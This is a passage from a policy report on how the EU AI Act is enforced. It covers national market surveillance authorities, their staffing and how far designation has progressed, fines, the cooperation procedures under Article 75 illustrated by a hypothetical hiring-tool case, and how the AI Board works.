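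Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has pressed for more staff for years. Before the model rules applied, he said the two enforcement units alone should have at least 200 people. They had 71 in mid-2026, by Politis' count. Uuk reports that after the break-ins, Voss accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said enforcement was "not on the level" it should be.

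In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as those on computing power and test results.

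The Commission has publicly responded to such criticism by saying that enforcement is under way. In Dublin, after Voss's remarks and before the open letter, Virkkunen said that the Commission stood ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This response does not address the letter's point about checking what companies declare. Article 92 already lets the Office do this, but in early December the Commission was still assessing written replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

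## How national authorities supervise other AI systems and work with the AI Office

Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A government can choose any kind of public entity, according to *The AI Act*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu. The authorities must be independent and have enough money, staff and technical means for the work.

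One market surveillance authority in each country must also serve as the single point of contact. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications, energy and other networks. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, it collects the names and responsibilities of all the German authorities, reports them to the Commission, and deals with the AI Office and other member states. A national authority can make some requests to the AI Office only through its country's contact point.

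### How far the member states have got

The deadline for all this was 2 August 2025. Six weeks later, the Commission's list had seven contact points (Euronews, 2025). According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, only Italy had been added by April 2026, and Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still had to formally adopt their decisions.

The list omits Finland and Hungary, which had appointed their authorities by then. In the latest full count, by the Future of Life Institute on 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both kinds of authority, and another 12 had appointed one of them, introduced a bill or announced a plan. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither. Germany, one of the 12, has since passed its law.

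Denmark was among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025. But when the transparency rules began to apply a year later, the responsible ministry said it was still working on appointing supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle the matter had lapsed with the March election. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law covers only the rules that applied at the time. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a person who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

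The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state that misses a deadline, and the case can end up before the Court of Justice. The Future of Life Institute's June overview mentions no such procedure. But Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, has written to governments to ask for a full list of authorities and their powers. The postponement of the high-risk rules has also given late states more time.

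### One lead regulator or many

Cyprus has given all three roles to its Commissioner of Communications. Companies there can take their questions to one regulator, but that regulator has to understand uses of AI as different as hiring and policing. Ireland instead made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Health and Safety Authority. A government minister is the contact point until a National AI Office, due by August 2026, takes over.

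Germany combines the two approaches. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says that since 29 July 2026 it has coordinated the other authorities and supervised sensitive uses such as worker management, education and critical infrastructure. The financial supervisor BaFin, the product inspectorates and the media authorities of the federal states (the Länder) remain responsible for their own fields. Kilian (2026), in an expert statement to the Bundestag, supported BaFin's role because BaFin already has experience checking AI components in banks' credit-risk models.

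Independence is harder to secure when an authority supervises the state itself. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a bill the German government introduced in March, would create an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur for AI in policing, migration and justice. But the agency would need the finance ministry's agreement before enforcing the Act on AI that federal tax authorities use. If the two did not agree in time, the ministry would take over the case and so supervise its own administration.

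That rule is not among the later amendments listed by Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, a report of the Bundestag's budget committee. The report also contains unusually detailed staffing figures:

| German authority | Posts needed for the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 |
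| ZITiS, which develops technology for the security agencies | 8 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |

The Bundesnetzagentur would have about as many posts for the Act as the AI Office has people in its safety unit. But these figures are estimates of need, and most of the money must still come from future federal budgets. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, put the increase at just over 60 people and argued that the new staff could handle the work only by using AI themselves.

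Germany's public administration will spend about €49 million a year on the Act, including €33 million spent by the Länder (federal states) and municipalities. The Länder supervise the AI systems of their own public bodies, although they may delegate this to the Bundesnetzagentur. *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, by the industry association Bitkom, warned of a patchwork if the 16 Länder do not work together, which could make enforcement uneven within Germany.

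Smaller countries may find it even harder to hire specialists. In March 2025, members of the AI Board were already reporting a lack of resources and technical experts, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

### Whether there are 2,000 authorities

The law firm CMS estimated in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that about 2,000 such authorities will apply the Act. The estimate is based mainly on the Commission's lists of existing product inspectorates, which may also have to inspect the AI in the products they oversee. The lists include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS counted another 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Every member state has named its own, and these bodies can demand documentation that companies keep under the Act.

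The estimate is a poor guide to how many authorities will handle AI cases. The lists cover 38 product categories, including some outside Annex I of the Act, such as crystal glass and textile labels. Many of the other bodies may never deal with a high-risk AI system.

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found only 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries, three of them outside the EU. That is too low for a full count, since Ireland alone has 15. The number of authorities with a substantial AI caseload is probably between 41 and the full count, and much closer to 41.

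### How a high-risk system passes through supervision

Supervision of some high-risk systems starts before they are sold. A testing or certification company that wants to assess these systems applies to the notifying authority in its country. The company becomes a notified body if the authority designates it and informs the Commission and the other member states. A notified body must be independent of the providers whose systems it assesses.

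The Act requires assessment by a notified body for certain biometric systems, and for AI in Annex I products that already need such an assessment under product law. The maker of the X-ray device may therefore need a notified body, but the Lyon firm can assess its own hiring tool. Bitkom fears that a shortage of assessors will delay products. The AI Office also depends on notified bodies for the systems in its remit, and the provider pays them.

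Once a system is on sale, the market surveillance authority can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, which anyone may file. It can demand documents and training data, but it can demand source code only if the code is necessary to judge compliance and the other material has proved insufficient. CMS considers even this limited power excessive in most cases, partly because few authorities could interpret the code. Authorities can, though, call on experts from the scientific panel.

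If a system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct it. If the company does not, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk. Uuk reports that from December 2027, certain deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights and send the authority the results.

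Article 99 sets the maximum fines. The limit is normally the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. If the Lyon firm has a turnover of €2 million, the limits are:

| Breach | Normal maximum | Maximum for the Lyon firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140,000 |
| Most other duties, including high-risk and transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €60,000 |
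| Incorrect or misleading information to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €20,000 |

Article 99 sets a lower cap on fines for small companies, but Article 101 has no such cap for small makers of general-purpose models. Article 99 also leaves each member state to write its own penalty rules and decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. Until a country passes those rules, its authority may be able to investigate but not to fine.

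In December 2026, national authorities can enforce only the prohibitions and the transparency rules. No authority can yet require the Lyon firm to meet the high-risk standards. An authority could act against the firm if its tool inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, because the Act already prohibits most emotion recognition at work.

There is little public evidence of national cases. Governments described their work on prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, but the official summary, the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), names no case or company. Authorities may be investigating in confidence. However, the summary also lists the appointment of market surveillance authorities among the meeting's topics, 15 months after the deadline for appointing them.

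### When a national authority needs the AI Office

Suppose it is 2028 and several women complain that the Lyon firm's tool ranks them below men with similar CVs. The French authority examines the firm's documents and finds no fault in the firm's own code. The bias may come from Mistral's model, which the firm did not train. Mistral must give its business customers documentation on what the model can and cannot do, but the documentation doesn't have to cover how the model treats men's and women's CVs.

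The French authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself, for example by asking Mistral. If it fails and cannot finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3) (reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance*). The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the hiring tool complies. The authority must keep the material confidential.

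This can go wrong if Mistral answers slowly and incompletely, because the authority might then spend months showing that it has made enough effort to get the information. The Office might also take a narrow view of what is relevant, and Article 75 gives the authority no right of appeal.

In the worst case, Mistral never tested how its model ranks CVs, so the Office has nothing to pass on. The Office could evaluate the model itself, but is unlikely to finish within 30 days. The French authority would do better to test the finished tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. That could show whether the tool discriminates, even if the cause remained unknown.

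Article 75(2) covers general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, that a deployer can use directly for a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruiter might paste CVs into a chatbot and ask it to rank them. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. They must also inform the AI Board and the other authorities.

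Since the Omnibus, this paragraph of the Act matters mainly for chatbots built on another company's model, because the AI Office alone supervises most chatbots whose maker also developed the model. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify who leads or pays for the evaluation. An evaluation could stall because the French authority and the Office each expect the other to do the testing.

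If Mistral had built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would be responsible for it, and the French authority could only ask the Office to act. Under Article 75(2a), the authority needs well-founded reasons to suspect a breach. Its request must name the company, set out the facts and the rules at issue, and go through the French contact point. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. If the Office opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome.

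The AI Office's four-month deadline applies only to deciding whether to use its powers. The Office can meet it by explaining why it will not act, and if it does act, Article 75 sets no time limit for the investigation. A request may not get a decision at all if the country has no contact point. France still had none in June 2026, when it had only a bill naming its authorities.

National authorities must also help the Office with inspections on their territory and with getting access to a public authority's data or AI system. In return, the Office must warn a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market, and must pass on serious incident reports to the authority in the country where the provider is based. The Office has few staff, so it may need this help as often as the national authorities need its information.

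### The AI Board

Each member state's senior representative on the AI Board has one vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers. Moldova has joined them, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The AI Office cannot vote, but it has considerable influence because it convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda and chairs the sub-groups.

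In its first rules of procedure, the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) agreed to seek consensus and, failing that, to decide by simple majority. In a written vote, a member who does not reply counts as agreeing. The Board can adopt non-binding opinions and recommendations on any matter concerning the Act. According to the European Commission, it and the Board have approved the voluntary codes of practice for GPAI models and for labelling AI-generated content.

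Two standing sub-groups handle much of the practical coordination, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The market surveillance group also serves as the Act's "administrative cooperation group", a forum that EU product law uses to bring together inspectors from different countries. In that role, it works independently and can adopt its own recommendations.

The chair has so far rotated every six months, from Hungary to Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland, which has given each country time to lead about two meetings. The Board was supposed to settle a permanent arrangement by January 2026, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that governments could not agree in time. On 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. The rules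 take effect at the next meeting, expected in early March 2027. At the present pace, an elected chair would lead about eight meetings, which would be enough time to check whether a slow government keeps its promises.

It is doubtful whether such a body can prevent uneven enforcement. But many differences between countries will come from uncertainty about a new law, and authorities can reduce those differences by comparing cases, without being forced to agree. The members seem to want this, since in March 2025 they called for a uniform interpretation of the Act and a more coordinated approach to penalties. The Commission can still settle disputes over particular measures under the safeguard procedure.

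But persuasion does little when a government has not appointed an authority or has given it too few staff. The Board's members represent the same governments that missed the deadline, so they have little reason to press one another hard. Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* and concluded that enforcing these rules is now a bigger test for the single market than the rules are.

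Giving the Board binding votes, like those of its GDPR counterpart, would not solve this problem, because the Board would have nothing to vote on if an authority opened no cases. The Board can help working authorities reach similar results, but only national governments can create and fund the missing authorities. If a government fails to do so, only the Commission or another member state can take it to court.
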